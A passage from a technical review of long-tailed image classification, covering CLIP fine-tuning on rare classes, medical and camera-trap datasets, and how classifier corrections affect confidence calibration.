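In *CUE*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that LIFT, a light fine-tuning method, turned many of CLIP's correct predictions on CIFAR-100-LT into errors, especially on tail classes. Most of these errors confused an image's class with a related one. They attribute this to the training labels, which treat every other class as equally wrong, and added a loss that also rewards scores for similar classes. Accuracy rose from 74.3 to 82.0 percent on Few classes and by 1.1 points on Many classes, but fell by 0.8 points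 on Medium classes. LIFT already corrects for class frequency and has no uneven norms, so the improvement must come from something other than fixing those two problems.

Pretraining helps less when the new images look unlike the pretraining images. *SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP on medical images. On photographs of skin lesions, the fine-tuned model beat a small network trained from scratch. But on chest X-rays, its average class accuracy was 20.8 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the small network, when both used a logit-adjusted loss.

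The X-ray results also show how much a correction can reduce accuracy on common classes. Switching CLIP's fine-tuning from cross-entropy to the logit-adjusted loss raised accuracy from 0 to 11.3 percent on Few classes and from 1.3 to 35.6 percent on Medium classes, but halved it on Many classes, from 31.9 to 15.6 percent. Because the test images kept their natural class frequencies, overall accuracy fell from 39.7 to 19.7 percent. Using features from the second-to-last layer raised Few accuracy further, to 14.2 percent, and Many accuracy by one point. The last layer had apparently lost some information about rare diseases that correcting its classifier could not restore.

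### Rare species in new places

*Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (Liu and Burghardt, 2026) studied 3.7 million North American images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. More than half of the images were of domestic cows. Liu and Burghardt capped each of the 48 classes at 100,000 images and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. Their best version, trained with a loss that sets larger margins for rare classes, reached 99.4 percent accuracy overall and 99.2 percent on tail classes.

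Those figures are misleading, because cameras take bursts of nearly identical pictures and a random split puts some of each burst in both the training and test sets. The same network scored 52.6 percent on images of nine tail species from a separate collection. It recognised 87.8 percent of coyotes but none of the 427 wild turkeys or 63 horses. It labelled 44 percent of the horses as cows and 30 percent as red deer. Ordinary cross-entropy with the same training schedule scored 48.3 percent, so the long-tail loss helped a little. Accuracy on wild turkeys and horses stayed near zero in every version.

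Liu and Burghardt attribute the errors to the features. The training pictures of horses are often blurred or show only part of the animal, while many pictures from the new locations were taken by infrared cameras at night. This explanation is plausible, but they changed the loss for the whole network and did not try correcting or refitting the classifier alone. A strong classifier bias toward cows could also explain some of the errors. Fitting a new classifier on balanced images from the new locations would show how much of the error comes from the features.

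Rarity isn't the whole explanation either. The network labelled 45 percent of the turkeys "unidentified bird", which is arguably correct. In a third collection, from Missouri, it recognised almost no wild boar, although boar are common in the training data. A change of location can evidently ruin accuracy on common classes too, and a correction based on class frequency can't account for that.

### Confidence after a correction

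Changing the classifier also changes how confident the network is. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports a probability of 80 percent. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big| ,$$

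where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$. Zhong and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained on long-tailed data were more overconfident than those trained on balanced data. Some of this comes simply from testing on balanced data. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 45.7 | 13.7 |
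| Retrained classifier | 50.3 | 9.0 |
| Learned scaling | 51.2 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, then retrained classifier | 51.7 | 5.6 |
| Mixup, then learned scaling | 52.0 | 2.2 |
| Full method with label-aware smoothing | 52.7 | 1.8 |

Correcting the classifier improved both accuracy and calibration here, but it doesn't do so everywhere. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, learned scaling gave 41.2 percent accuracy with a calibration error of 36.3, so average confidence must have been close to 78 percent. The full method reduced the error to 4.8. On iNaturalist, learned scaling after mixup made the network underconfident, with an error of 9.4. A correction can therefore move confidence in either direction.

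A simpler remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant. If two classes have logits of 6 and 3, the first has a probability of 95 percent. Dividing both logits by 2 lowers that to 82 percent but leaves the ranking unchanged. In a classifier without bias terms, shortening all the weight vectors by the same factor would have the same effect. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), temperature scaling cut the calibration error on CIFAR-10-LT from 9.4 to 3.4 and left accuracy at 85.3 percent.

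One temperature may not suit both common and rare classes. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that class imbalance makes calibration much worse on CIFAR-100-LT, where most high-confidence predictions are of common classes. Its method adapts the temperature to each prediction. Another method that also calibrated well sometimes lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

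A low calibration error can also hide serious faults. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) reports a ten-class test in which networks trained with cross-entropy on long-tailed data had small calibration errors but only about 16 percent balanced accuracy, because they gave every class nearly the same probability. Errors in different groups can also cancel. Suppose a bin has an average confidence of 70 percent and contains equal numbers of head and tail images. If the network is right on 90 percent of the head images and 50 percent of the tail images, its overall accuracy in the bin is also 70 percent, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error. Anyone who relies on a corrected network's confidence should therefore measure calibration separately for common and rare classes.
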